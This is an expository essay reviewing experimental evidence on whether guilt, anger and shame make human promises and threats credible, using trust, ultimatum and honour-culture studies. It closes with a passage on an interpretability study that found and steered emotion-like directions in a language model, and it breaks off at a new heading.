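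Some of what looks like guilt may be a preference for fairness. A trustee who prefers equal payoffs may return money without caring what the investor expected. *Guilt and Fairness* reports a trust game that doubled the investor's payoffs. The two motives predict opposite effects of this change on trustworthiness, and the results suggested that equality was the main motive. But a preference for equality can't by itself explain why promises change behaviour, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

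### Measuring guilt itself

In all these experiments, researchers inferred guilt from people's choices. The psychologists Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003) instead tried to induce it by having some participants describe a time they had felt guilty, between rounds of a repeated bargaining game. Uncooperative players who did this became more cooperative afterwards than similar players who did not. In a second experiment, people who felt guilty after making a selfish offer were much more likely to make a generous one a week later.

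The first experiment is better evidence that guilt changes behaviour, because the guilt came from an unrelated memory. In the second, people who felt guilty may have been more considerate to begin with. Both experiments involved repeated dealings, so treating a partner better might also have served participants' own interests.

Luke Chang, Alec Smith, Martin Dufwenberg and Alan Sanfey (2011) looked for guilt aversion by scanning trustees' brains during a trust game and asking them how much they thought each investor expected back. Most trustees returned close to that amount, and said afterwards that they would have felt guiltier if they had returned less. When trustees matched the expectation, the scans showed more activity in regions including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which other studies associate with unpleasant feelings and inner conflict. When they returned less,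 the scans showed more activity in regions associated with reward, such as the nucleus accumbens.

This pattern fits the idea that trustees give up a reward to avoid a bad feeling they expect. But the insula is active in many states, including pain and disgust, so identifying the feeling as guilt requires the trustees' own reports as well as the scans.

People also feel guilt when they actually break a promise. In *Predictable and predictive emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014), 229 pairs of students played a trust game in which the investor could keep $5 or give it up so that the trustee received $20. Before the investor chose, each trustee promised to send back a specific sum. Nearly all promised more than $5, and 81% of those whom investors trusted returned at least what they had promised.

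The players then rated their emotions from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). Promise-breakers reported more guilt and shame than promise-keepers, and both feelings grew with the shortfall. Schniter and Sheremeta estimate that a trustee who returned exactly what she had promised would rate her guilt at about 1.2, and one who fell $10 short at about 2.6. Investors who received less than the promised sum were angrier and more frustrated.

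The experimenters then announced an unexpected second game with the same partners. Trustees could write a message first, and those who felt guiltier were more likely to apologize. Investors who received an apology were more likely to trust again, but guilt did not significantly predict how much trustees returned in the second game. An apology was therefore a better sign of how the trustee felt than of what she would do. Apologies that require no sacrifice have the same weakness in Rosenstock and O'Connor's models.

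### Larger stakes and vaguer promises

A trustee in these experiments usually gives up only a few dollars by keeping her word, so even a weak conscience may be enough to make her keep it. The British television show *Golden Balls* offered a harder test. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Stealing therefore never paid less than splitting, whatever the other player chose. The contestants talked before choosing, and almost all of them indicated that they would split.

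Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) analysed these decisions, where the average jackpot exceeded $20,000. About 53% of contestants split. They split more often when the jackpot was small for the show, even if it was large by everyday standards. Larger temptations therefore reduce cooperation, as the trust game with a fixed guilt penalty predicts, but many people resisted temptations hundreds of times larger than those in the laboratory.

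In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder sorted contestants' statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. "I will split" is both. "I want us both to go home with something" only implies an intention, and "I'll split if you do" depends on the other player. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split than those who gave a plain promise. Turmunkh and colleagues suggest that people who plan to steal still dislike lying, so they choose words they can later interpret as true.

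This is good evidence that breaking one's word is uncomfortable even for people who betray a partner. Someone with no such aversion would make whichever promise was most convincing. Listeners can also use this aversion to judge credibility, by pressing for an explicit promise and treating evasion as a warning. This would be less reliable with a speaker who was comfortable telling a direct lie.

*Golden Balls* can't show what people do unobserved, because friends, employers and strangers would see the broadcast. Contestants who split may have been protecting their reputations, and those who stole may have thought the money was worth the embarrassment. Vague wording would help a contestant justify stealing to the audience as well as to herself.

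### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The anonymous experiments refute the view that people keep promises only when they calculate that it will benefit them. They provide less evidence about why people evolved another motive for keeping promises, since all three accounts allow for some honesty under anonymity. Deck and colleagues' double-blind result is some evidence against the reputation account, on which promise-keeping should weaken as exposure becomes less likely. The result isn't decisive, because the original experiment was already so anonymous that the extra secrecy may have seemed unimportant to participants.

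The commitment account also requires honest people to do better than liars, and in these games they don't. In Charness and Dufwenberg's $5 version, investors trusted 92% of the trustees who made a promise. At that rate, a trustee who always kept her promise would earn about $9.60 on average, while one who always broke it would earn about $13.25. For honest trustees to earn more, investors would have to trust them more than 1.8 times as often as dishonest ones. But the investors saw only a written message, so the game is hardly a fair test of a theory about faces, voices and acquaintance.

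A fairer experiment would let some investors meet the trustee before deciding and show others only the written promise. In both groups, the trustees' decisions would stay secret and investors would know nothing about their past conduct. If honest trustees earned more than liars when investors had met them, but less when investors had only read the promise, that would provide the most important missing evidence for the commitment account. If honest trustees never earned more than liars, even when investors had talked with them at length and knew what was at stake, guilt could hardly have evolved by attracting partners in this way.

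To test the reputation account, experimenters could vary the chance that others would hear about a broken promise, from almost certain to almost none, and check that participants believed what they were told. If promise-keeping fell steadily as exposure became less likely, that would favour the view that the emotion guards reputation. If it stayed level among people with strong guilt, that would favour either the commitment or the mismatch account, and choosing between those two would depend on the evidence about whether others can recognize guilt.

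Neither experiment would show whether having a conscience benefits people over a lifetime. To find out, researchers would have to follow people in small communities where they choose their own partners for work and trade, and compare those prone to guilt with those who aren't. If newcomers chose guilt-prone people more often without knowing their records, that would support Frank's theory. If guilt-prone people did better mostly by keeping existing partners, that would favor Trivers's explanation.

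## Does anger make threats believable and get them carried out?

Guilt can make a trustee keep a promise that nobody could enforce. Anger can make threats credible in the same way only if angry people retaliate even when it leaves them worse off, and others can tell beforehand that they will. Experiments show fairly clearly that people do retaliate when it leaves them worse off, although anger may not be their only motive. It is much less certain that others can predict this.

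### Refusing money

Responders in ultimatum games reject offers of about 20% of the total roughly half the time, as Xiao and Houser (2005) note in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*. Individual experiments have found rejection rates from about a third to two thirds.

If half of responders refuse low offers, a proposer who offers 2 out of 10 keeps 8 half the time, or 4 on average. An even split earns the proposer more, about 5, because almost everyone accepts it. But unless proposers can tell who will refuse, calm responders get the same offers as angry ones, and they also keep the money when an offer is low.

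Xiao and Houser suspected that responders refuse low offers partly because they have no other way to show how they feel. In their experiment, 148 pairs of students at George Mason University divided $20 once. In 86 of the pairs, the responder could send the proposer a written message with the decision. The proposer had already made his offer, so the message couldn't influence it. Responders who couldn't write refused 12 of 20 offers of $4 or less, compared with 6 of 19 for those who could. One who accepted $4 wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Independent readers classified the messages from 15 of those 19 responders as negative.

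This is hard to square with the commitment account, because a proposer has much less to fear from an angry note than from losing $16. If responders can satisfy their anger with an insult, that anger is a weak guarantee of retaliation. The numbers are small, though, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Xiao and Houser also suggest that responders may have used the message as a punishment, or to deny that taking the money meant accepting an inferior position. The second possibility fits the reputation account better, since it concerns what the proposer will think of them.

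### Refusals that don't hurt the proposer

In an impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. If he offers 2 out of 10, refusing leaves him with 8 and her with nothing. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal.

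A preference for equality can't explain these refusals, because they widen the gap between the players from 6 to 8. Nor can a desire for revenge, since the proposer loses nothing. Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger leads people to disregard immediate consequences and so commits them to behave consistently. Someone who refuses an insulting offer even when refusing achieves nothing will surely refuse when it hurts the proposer, so others have good reason to believe her threats.

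All of this is compatible with the reputation account. Yamagishi and colleagues say that consistent behaviour maintains a reputation over time, and an emotion that evolved to protect reputation could easily operate in private. In Delton and colleagues' simulations, agents evolved to act cautiously even when they correctly believed that they would not meet a partner again. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) found that some people refused unfair offers in private, but significantly more did so in public. The mismatch account can also explain the private refusals, as misfires of an emotion that evolved in conditions where little stayed private.

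A later experiment casts doubt on how common such refusals are. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, 2023) had 156 students in Utrecht play 48 rounds with changing partners. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80–20 split without knowing whether a refusal would cost them their share, so unfair offers were equally common in both cases. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers when refusing hurt the proposer and only 6.5% when it didn't, although they reported feeling angrier in the second case. Buskens and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments relied partly on preset offers, which may have made participants doubt that their choices affected a real proposer.

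They conclude that people refuse because of their preferences about how others should be treated, rather than out of anger. This follows only if anger makes people ignore consequences. In Frank's briefcase example, Jones goes to court because he wants to see Smith punished, and he would have no reason to throw away his own money while Smith kept the briefcase. Anger of that kind should produce many refusals in the ultimatum game and few in the impunity game, as happened in Utrecht.

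Better evidence against anger as the cause of refusals comes from sensors that Buskens and colleagues attached to the faces of four responders in each session. Activity in the muscle used for frowning did not predict which unfair offers they refused. However, each of these responders received only about 20 unfair offers. Even the highest average anger rating was below "moderately", so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone is furious.

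### Reading anger in a face

In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested whether looking angry makes a threat more effective. Online proposers decided how to divide a dollar after reading the responder's demand and watching a short clip of her face. The responder was an actress who looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference.

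Reed and DeScioli attribute the pattern to how believable each demand already was. Responders often reject offers of less than half, so a demand for 50% is credible without an angry face. A demand for 70% sounds like a bluff, and an angry face makes it more convincing.

But the actress had no decision to make and didn't intend to refuse anything. Her success shows that proposers respond to an angry face, and that someone who isn't angry can make one. If people could easily fake anger in everyday life, others would learn to ignore angry faces. Looking angry can also backfire. According to *The value of a smile*, responders are less likely to accept offers from proposers with angry faces.

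In *Predictably Angry*, Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) studied people who made real decisions. They photographed and filmed 131 students in Tilburg before telling them anything about the game. A proposer then offered each student either €5 or €2 out of €9. Everyone offered €5 accepted, but 20 of the 69 offered €2 refused. Observers in Amsterdam saw pairs of these 69 students, one who had refused and one who had accepted, and guessed which one had refused.

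With photographs, observers were right 54.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With silent video clips, they were right 51.7% of the time, not significantly better than chance. The published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), describes the result for photographs as 10% better than random guessing.

Accuracy this low would not make anger profitable in their game. Suppose proposers used what they saw to offer €5 to 55% of angry responders and 45% of calm ones, and €2 to the rest, which matches choosing correctly in 55% of pairs. An angry responder, who refuses every €2 offer, would earn €2.75 on average, and a calm one would earn €3.35. Observers did better with the angriest responders, identifying them from photographs in about 62% of pairs. If proposers offered €5 to 62% of these responders and 38% of calm ones, the angriest would earn €3.10 on average, only €0.04 less than the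 calm ones.

The 62% figure needs some caution because van Leeuwen and colleagues measured anger directly in only 25 responders. They estimated the others' anger from facial asymmetry, which had predicted anger among the 25. The better results for the "angriest" responders may therefore show mainly that observers noticed asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real cue, since always choosing the more asymmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time, but nobody yet knows how well it works outside this group of students. People who have known someone for years have far more to go on than a photograph, and none of these experiments tested them.

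### How making a threat can make someone angrier

A threat may also become credible because making it changes what the speaker expects. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, start from the idea that people get angry when they end up with less than they expected. In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or she can grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her so that both get nothing. The second player's utility is

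own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money,

where frustration is the gap between what he expected and the most he can still get, and θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her.

Suppose θ is 0.03. If he was sure she would share, he expected $13. After she grabs, he can get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 0.03 × 10 × 17 = −2.1 to him and punishing her is worth 0, so he punishes her. If he had thought she was equally likely to share or grab, and had planned to accept if she grabbed, he would have expected only $8. His frustration would be 5 and accepting would be worth 0.45, so he would take the $3.

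If he threatens to punish her and thinks she believes him, he will expect her to share. He will then be more frustrated if she grabs, and will want to carry out the threat. The threat commits him by raising his own expectations, whereas in guilt aversion a promise commits the speaker by raising the listener's. If he thinks she has dismissed the threat, his expectations stay low, so he will be less angry if she grabs and less inclined to punish her.

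Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory with 294 participants at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds with randomly changing partners. In half the sessions, second players could send a message. The table shows the results for the games in which the message came before the first player's only move.

| | No messages | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First players who shared | 38% | 57% |
| Chance of punishment that first players expected, on average | 41% | 60% |
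| Chance of punishing that second players reported for themselves, on average | 38% | 45% |
| Second players who punished after a grab | 29% | 28% |

More than half the messages were threats, and they seem to have worked. First players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When first players grabbed instead, second players who had made a threat punished them 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who hadn't.

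Part of that last difference probably reflects who chose to threaten. Players who described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers sent more threats, and allowing messages did not raise the overall rate of punishment. But the same players punished more often in rounds where they had made a threat than in rounds where they hadn't. The intentions to punish in the table cover everyone, including players whose partners shared. They rose by seven percentage points when players could send messages, which suggests that threatening slightly strengthens the resolve to punish.

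Messages raised first players' expectations of punishment much more than second players' intentions to punish. Without messages, first players judged the risk about right, but with messages they expected punishment 60% of the time, while second players put their own chance of punishing at 45%. First players in this experiment therefore believed threats more than they should have. The threats also mostly benefited the people who made them, since messages raised second players' earnings and lowered first players'.

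Second players also punished less often when they had to give up more money to do it. Without messages, they punished 65% of grabs when punishing meant giving up $1, but only 8% when it meant giving up $5. The formula predicts a steep fall in punishment. When punishing means giving up $1, the grabber loses $19, and a fully frustrated player punishes if θ is above about 0.005. When punishing means giving up $5, the grabber loses $15, and θ has to be above about 0.033. So a threat backed by ordinary anger is most believable when carrying it out would hurt the other person far more than the person making it.

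The formula also predicts that nobody will refuse an offer in an impunity game, because refusing can't reduce what the proposer gets. This fits the Utrecht results quite well. If Yamagishi and colleagues are right that a third of people refuse anyway, those people must have some motive besides the urge to hurt the offender.

### Anger as bargaining

Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides propose a different theory, in which anger evolved to bargain for better treatment. It starts from the weight one person gives another's welfare. Someone who gives a friend's welfare half the weight of their own would impose a loss of 2 on the friend to gain 1, but not a loss of 9 to gain 4. People get angry when someone's behaviour reveals a lower weight than they feel entitled to. They then threaten harm or withdraw help until the offender gives their welfare more weight.

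The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger* gives the example of a woman who ruins your silk scarf. Though the scarf is equally ruined either way, you would feel little or no anger if she used it as a tourniquet to stop her child from bleeding to death, but would probably be angry if she wiped ketchup off her face with it because she couldn't be bothered to reach for a napkin.

*The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) tested such predictions in 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and among the Shuar of Ecuador. Participants said they would be angrier when the harm was large, when the offender gained little from it, and when the offender knew who would be harmed. The situations were imagined, so the answers are evidence about what makes people angry, but not about what they will sacrifice to retaliate.

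If anger exists only to deter, it is hard to explain why people are less angry when the offender gains more. A thief with more to gain takes a stronger threat to stop, so people should be angrier about profitable thefts. On the bargaining theory, a large gain is a partial excuse, because even someone who cared about the victim might have done the same.

The theories also differ about when anger should end. Sell and colleagues point out that a sincere apology usually ends it, even if the offender offers no compensation. That makes sense if the aim of anger is to get better treatment in future, but it makes anger a poorer commitment device, because a thief who expects an apology to satisfy Jones can keep the briefcase and apologize. Bargaining for future treatment also has little point with a stranger who is about to leave. Students told Fehr and Henrich that they would be far angrier at a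 long-term partner than at a stranger, which fits both the bargaining theory and the reputation account well.

On the bargaining theory, people with more bargaining power should also get angry more easily. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides found this in stronger men and more attractive women, and their explanation is that such people could once do more harm or withhold greater benefits. This evidence is less useful for choosing between the theories, since a threat is also more useful to someone who can carry it out effectively. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology also regards it as evidence against theories that attribute anger mainly to frustration, such as the one behind *Credible Threats*. A clearer test would be to treat people badly when they fully expect it. They should stay calm if frustration causes anger, but on the bargaining theory they should get angry if they feel entitled to better.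 Second players at Virginia Tech were more likely to punish if they had expected the other player to share. This favours the frustration theory, but players who expected to be treated well may also have felt more entitled to it.

There is less disagreement about the angry face. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) accept that it is a signal but argue that its form evolved to make a person look stronger. An angry face could both make someone look stronger and show that they mean to carry out a threat. How strong the other person looked should hardly have mattered to proposers who were dividing a dollar online with someone who couldn't reach them, but an evolved response to angry faces might have influenced them anyway.

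### When anger can't be called off

An apology or an angry note can end a quarrel before anyone retaliates, which limits the harm anger does but also makes anger less reliable as a threat. Nothing stopped the retaliation in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys. Frank's book opens with a massacre of McCoys by Hatfields, which, as Prospect notes, brought revenge. Each time one side carried out its threat, the other side had a new wrong to avenge.

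Stronger anger can lead to more deaths, even if it deters some killings. Suppose each killing has a fixed chance of provoking another. A first killing then leads to one more on average if the chance is 50%, and to nine more if it is 90%. That makes ten deaths instead of two, so the angrier families would have to prevent more than four in five first killings to have fewer deaths overall. A family might still prefer the 90% chance if most of its neighbours backed down, because it would be safer every day and would rarely suffer a feud.

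Feuds show the danger of both sides being committed to revenge. A Hatfield who wanted peace had to persuade the McCoys that his family would not strike again, and the record of revenge that made the family's threats credible also made that promise very hard to believe. Feuds don't prove that anger evolved to make threats credible, because a family that left a killing unavenged might also have lost standing with everyone who heard about it.

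## Does shame bind people, or only track who is watching?

A man who avenges his brother so that his neighbours won't call him a coward acts from shame as well as anger. Shame can also stop a trustee from pocketing an investor's money if she thinks people will hear about it. But shame is the hardest of the three emotions for the commitment account to explain, because that account relies on emotions that hold people to their word even when nobody will find out. If shame depends on an audience, it seems to belong to the reputation account.

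### How closely shame follows disapproval

*Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) proposes that shame evolved to protect people from being devalued by others. People care less about the welfare of someone they devalue, so they help that person less and harm them more. The theory predicts that people will expect to feel most ashamed of whatever would most lower them in others' eyes.

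To test this, Sznycer and colleagues wrote 29 short scenarios, such as being a bad parent, being ungenerous or having poor table manners. Some participants rated how negatively they would view another person in each scenario, and others rated how much shame they would feel in it themselves. Sznycer (2018) later made the same kind of comparison in small communities around the world with very different languages and livelihoods.

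| Participants | Correlation between shame and disapproval |
|---|---|
| 118 Americans, recruited online | 0.69 |
| 155 Indians, recruited online | 0.79 |
| 165 Israelis, recruited at a university | 0.67 |
| 899 people in 15 small communities | 0.84 on average |

The match seems fairly specific to shame. In a second experiment with 351 Americans and Indians, disapproval correlated with shame at about 0.8 in both countries, but with anxiety at only 0.37 and 0.57, and with sadness at 0.23 and 0.36. Sznycer and colleagues left out guilt because participants might have treated it as another word for shame, so their results can't show whether guilt follows disapproval less closely than shame does.

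These correlations also have a simpler explanation. If people judge themselves by the standards they apply to others, they will be most ashamed of whatever they most disapprove of, even if they never think about an audience.

If Sznycer and colleagues are right, shame may add little to the credibility of a promise. According to *The evolution of shame and its display*, the shame people anticipate depends on how much disapproval an act would bring, weighted by the chance that others will discover it. Suppose exposure would shame the trustee as much as losing 60. She will return the investor's 15 only if the chance of exposure is above one in four. A trustee who felt no shame, but calculated that exposure would lose her 60 in future dealings, would make the same choice. So the more accurately shame reflects the danger to someone's standing, the less it changes what they would do out of prudent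 self-interest.

*The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that shame rises with disapproval even among acts that are about equally disgraceful. But this correlation shows only which acts people find more shameful than others, so their shame could be larger than the real danger. Like guilt, shame can also restrain people who give too little weight to the future, because they feel it immediately.

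Even strong shame discourages an act without ruling it out. According to UC Santa Barbara's announcement of the 2018 research, natural selection would have worked against a person who did only what others wanted. People have to weigh disapproval against what they stand to gain, so they will sometimes give in to a large enough temptation.

### Ashamed but innocent

Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018), in *The true trigger of shame*, separated the effects of disapproval and wrongdoing on shame. They asked American adults to imagine being a waiter who puts a $50 bill into a shared tip box and takes out $50 in change. Participants had done nothing wrong in this scenario, but they expected to feel more shame if two colleagues walked in just as they were taking the money out, which looked like theft, and somewhat more still if the colleagues stared straight at them.

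In a second experiment, 57 women met in small groups and then decided privately how much of their earnings to put into a common fund. Robertson and colleagues told a random half that nobody wanted to keep working with them, and showed them comments blaming their low contributions. These women felt more ashamed than the others, and how much they had actually contributed made no difference to their shame. Even among the 25 women who had contributed everything, those apparently rejected by their group reported more shame, though the difference was only marginally significant in such a small sample.

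A false rumour can shame even a trustee who returns the money, which weakens shame as a guarantee of promises. This also counts against the view of some psychologists that shame comes from finding fault with oneself, and that concern about other people's opinions only follows from it.

Shame can support a promise only where gossip is reasonably accurate. Suppose again that exposure would shame her as much as losing 60. If others would suspect her 50% of the time when she cheats and never when she doesn't, cheating adds 30 in expected shame, more than the 15 she would gain. But if they would also suspect her 30% of the time when she is honest, cheating adds only 12, and she does better to keep the money.

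### Shame felt alone

People report feeling shame in private. In accounts of shame and guilt that the psychologist June Tangney and colleagues collected in 1996, shame was no more likely than guilt to have occurred in front of others. But people who are alone may still expect to be found out. Someone who fails an exam may feel ashamed in an empty room because her family will soon ask about the result. The accounts don't show whether the distress remains when a person is certain that nobody will ever know, which is what matters for a promise. If it does, it restrains people in the same way as guilt, even if they call it shame.

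The anthropologist Daniel Fessler traces shame to the experience of being in an inferior position. An ashamed person lowers their head and slumps, which conveys submission and can appease someone more powerful. He thinks a second kind of shame developed from this one. People feel it when they break a norm of their group, and it encourages them to conform. Since many norms concern cooperation, this second kind could help make people reliable partners.

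Robertson and colleagues doubt that shame requires a broken norm, because women who had contributed everything could hardly have broken one. But rejection by an entire group also puts a person in an inferior position, so Fessler's older form of shame could explain the result. Neither Robertson's team nor Sznycer's designed its experiments to distinguish between evolutionary theories of shame.

Displays of shame may also help spread norms. *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms* (Schaumberg and Skowronek, 2022) found that people who see someone express shame draw strong conclusions about what the norms are and adjust their own behaviour to fit. A trustee who looks ashamed of repaying too little therefore shows onlookers that people here are expected to keep their promises.

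Sznycer and colleagues point out that looking ashamed softens the reaction of people who already know about an offence, but makes others suspect one. A cheat who hasn't been caught therefore has good reason to hide her shame.

### When shame makes people cooperate

In 2008 Ilona de Hooge and colleagues published four experiments that they took as evidence that shame is a commitment device. In one of them, Dutch students took two short tests in groups. Some were then told that they had scored 9 out of 20 while the others in their group had scored 16 or more, and the rest of the group was told this too. The scores were invented. Each student then received ten coins, each worth €0.50 if kept and €1 to a partner if given away.

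Shame made no significant difference to how much students gave if they generally preferred equal divisions. Students who generally preferred to do well for themselves gave more after a humiliating score if their partner had seen it, averaging 5.4 coins compared with 3.6 from similar students who had received an ordinary score. If the partner knew nothing about the score, the shamed students gave 3.4 coins and the others 4.1, which was not a significant difference. Two other experiments, in which students only imagined playing the game, produced the same pattern, although the statistical result was borderline in two of the three games.

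These students had broken no promise and harmed nobody. They were generous to people who had seen them fail, which looks more like repairing an image than keeping a commitment. De Hooge and colleagues rejected this interpretation because ashamed students in their fourth experiment preferred to help anonymously rather than publicly. But ashamed people often want to avoid attention, so this preference is weak evidence that the students didn't care what others thought.

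Guilt about an unrelated memory made uncooperative players in Ketelaar and Au's experiment more generous, but shame had no such effect on how people treated outsiders.

Shame doesn't always lead to repair, even when the partner knows. *A functionalist account of shame-induced behaviour* (2011) reports that ashamed people first try to restore their position, but are less inclined to do so when it is too risky or difficult. A trustee who could easily repay an investor might do so out of shame, but might avoid the investor if he had already spent the money. *The general sociometer shame* (de Hooge, 2014) describes shame as a gauge that warns people when groups may exclude them. This view is much closer to the reputation account than to Frank's theory.

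### Insults and honour

Shame can also support threats. In what anthropologists call a culture of honour, a man who puts up with an insult loses standing, so he may retaliate to avoid the shame of seeming weak. Suppose he would lose 4 by hitting back, but losing face in front of his neighbours would feel as bad as losing 6. He will hit back, and anyone who knows the neighbours are watching has good reason to expect it.

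*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) argues that honor norms took hold in the American South because many early settlers were herders. Herds are easy to steal, and law enforcement on the frontier was weak or far away, so herders benefited from a reputation for retaliating over even small affronts.

Three experiments tested whether the norms survive among white male students at the University of Michigan (83 in the first, 173 in the second and 148 in the third). Some had grown up in the South and others in the North. As a student walked down a corridor, an actor bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Students in a comparison group walked the same route undisturbed.

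In the first experiment, students then completed a story in which a man tries to kiss someone else's fiancée. In the second, researchers measured the students' cortisol, which is associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance. In the third, a 250-pound man walked straight at each student down a passage too narrow for both of them.

| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
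|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance at which they gave way | 37 inches | 108 inches | 59 inches | 75 inches |

Students in the third experiment also guessed what another man thought of them. Southerners who had been insulted in front of him thought he saw them as less manly, but they didn't rate themselves as less manly. We would expect this of shame, which concerns other people's opinions.

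Southerners behaved just as aggressively whether or not anyone else had witnessed the insult, which shame does not easily explain. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the audience made no difference because it consisted of strangers the students would never see again. That may be right, but anger could also have caused the aggression, and shame may have had little to do with it.

The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a critical review of one textbook's account of these experiments, notes that only one of the four findings the textbook features, the confrontation in the corridor, gave a clear statistical result. Insulted southerners looked somewhat angrier than northerners in the first experiment, but the difference wasn't significant, and the later experiments gave inconsistent results. Several other measures, including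 willingness to accept electric shocks, showed no effect of the insult. According to the review, there was no known direct replication.

IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci (2007), in *A Bumpy Train Ride*, ran a modified version on a Dutch train. An actor bumped into 21 men and told them to watch it. Observers judged the men who cared more about honour to be considerably angrier, but the sample was tiny and the study didn't measure retaliation. In related work, small experiments had suggested that men become more supportive of war when their masculinity is threatened, but a replication with more than 2,000 men didn't confirm this.

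Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. *Beyond the Dichotomy* (Lopez, 2024) scored every American state on its honour norms and found that the scores predicted homicide rates. *Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis* (Kim and Guerzhoy) found that southerners were more likely to retaliate online. Both findings are compatible with shame-backed threats, but states and regions differ in many other ways, and neither finding shows what any individual felt.

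None of this research directly tested whether honour makes threats credible, because nobody measured whether opponents backed down. One hint that it does is that southerners who had not been insulted gave way to the large man sooner than anyone else. Cohen and colleagues suggest that southern politeness may be a way of avoiding conflict. If people are careful not to offend because they expect retaliation, they find the threat credible.

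### Guilt and shame as separate devices

Guilt and shame often occur together, as they did in Schniter and Sheremeta's promise-breakers. But Sznycer (2019) argues that they are distinct adaptations with different functions, and the difference matters most when people can hide what they have done. In an example from Sznycer and colleagues, someone who would feel guilty about infidelity might stay faithful, whereas someone who would feel only shame might have the affair and conceal it.

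The same thing can happen in the trust game. Suppose the shame of exposure would again be as bad for the trustee as losing 60 units, and the chance of exposure is 50%. She can spend 2 units on hiding what she did, which reduces that chance to 5%. The table compares her with a trustee who feels no shame but would feel guilt as bad as losing 20 units if she kept the money.

| What the trustee does | Worth to her if she feels only shame | Worth to her if she feels only guilt |
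|---|---|---|
| Returns 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Keeps 30 without hiding it | 0 | 10 |
| Keeps 30 and hides it | 25 | 8 |

Shame alone leads her to cheat and cover it up, while guilt leads her to return the money. This may be why people kept their promises despite the extra secrecy in Deck and colleagues' double-blind experiment, where shame would have had little effect. Shame would be enough if hiding the theft cost her more than 12, so an investor can make shame more effective by demanding receipts or dealing with her in front of people she knows.

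For shame to bind someone to a promise, the audience must also disapprove of breaking it. If a trustee's friends admire people who cheat outsiders, shame gives her no reason to repay an outsider and may even discourage her from doing so. Guilt and shame can then push someone toward opposite actions, as when a man would feel guilty about killing his brother's murderer but ashamed to let him live.

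One advantage of shame over guilt is that an investor can often tell whether it will work without being able to read anyone's character. He needs to know who will hear about the deal, what they think of cheats and whether the trustee depends on their good opinion. In a small town he may know all of this about someone he has never met.

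## Do language models have anything that works like guilt or anger?

Language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, learn to write from human text, so they can produce fluent apologies and angry warnings. An investor who let one handle his money would want to know whether those apologies and warnings reflect anything inside the model that affects what it does next.

An emotion must pass five tests to make promises or threats credible, and none of them requires a language model to feel anything. A breach or a wrong must trigger the emotion, because a trustee who feels guilty at random gives an investor no assurance. It must last until she acts on it, even if the subject changes in the meantime, and it must outweigh what she would gain by ignoring it. Other people must be able to detect it before they rely on her, and she must be unable to switch it off when it becomes inconvenient.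 Unlike a person, a language model also has a developer who can change how it behaves.

### Finding emotions in a model's activity

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. As a model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, which make up its internal activity. A concept such as sadness often corresponds to a pattern in these numbers, called a direction, that can be more or less strongly present.

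The researchers listed 171 emotion words. For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experiences that emotion, for a total of 205,200. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity for each emotion, leaving out the opening words, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to isolate what was distinctive about each, and removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

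They then checked the directions on new text. Each responded strongly to passages that fitted its emotion, including some that never named it. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" direction responded more strongly and the "calm" direction less strongly, so the directions respond to a passage's meaning, not just its emotional words.

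To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers amplified or suppressed them while the model was working, which is called steering. In one experiment the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers rated the activities from its choices, much as chess players are rated from their games. Amplifying "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and amplifying "hostile" lowered it by 303. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns functional emotions, because they affect behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything.

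### Whose guilt is it?

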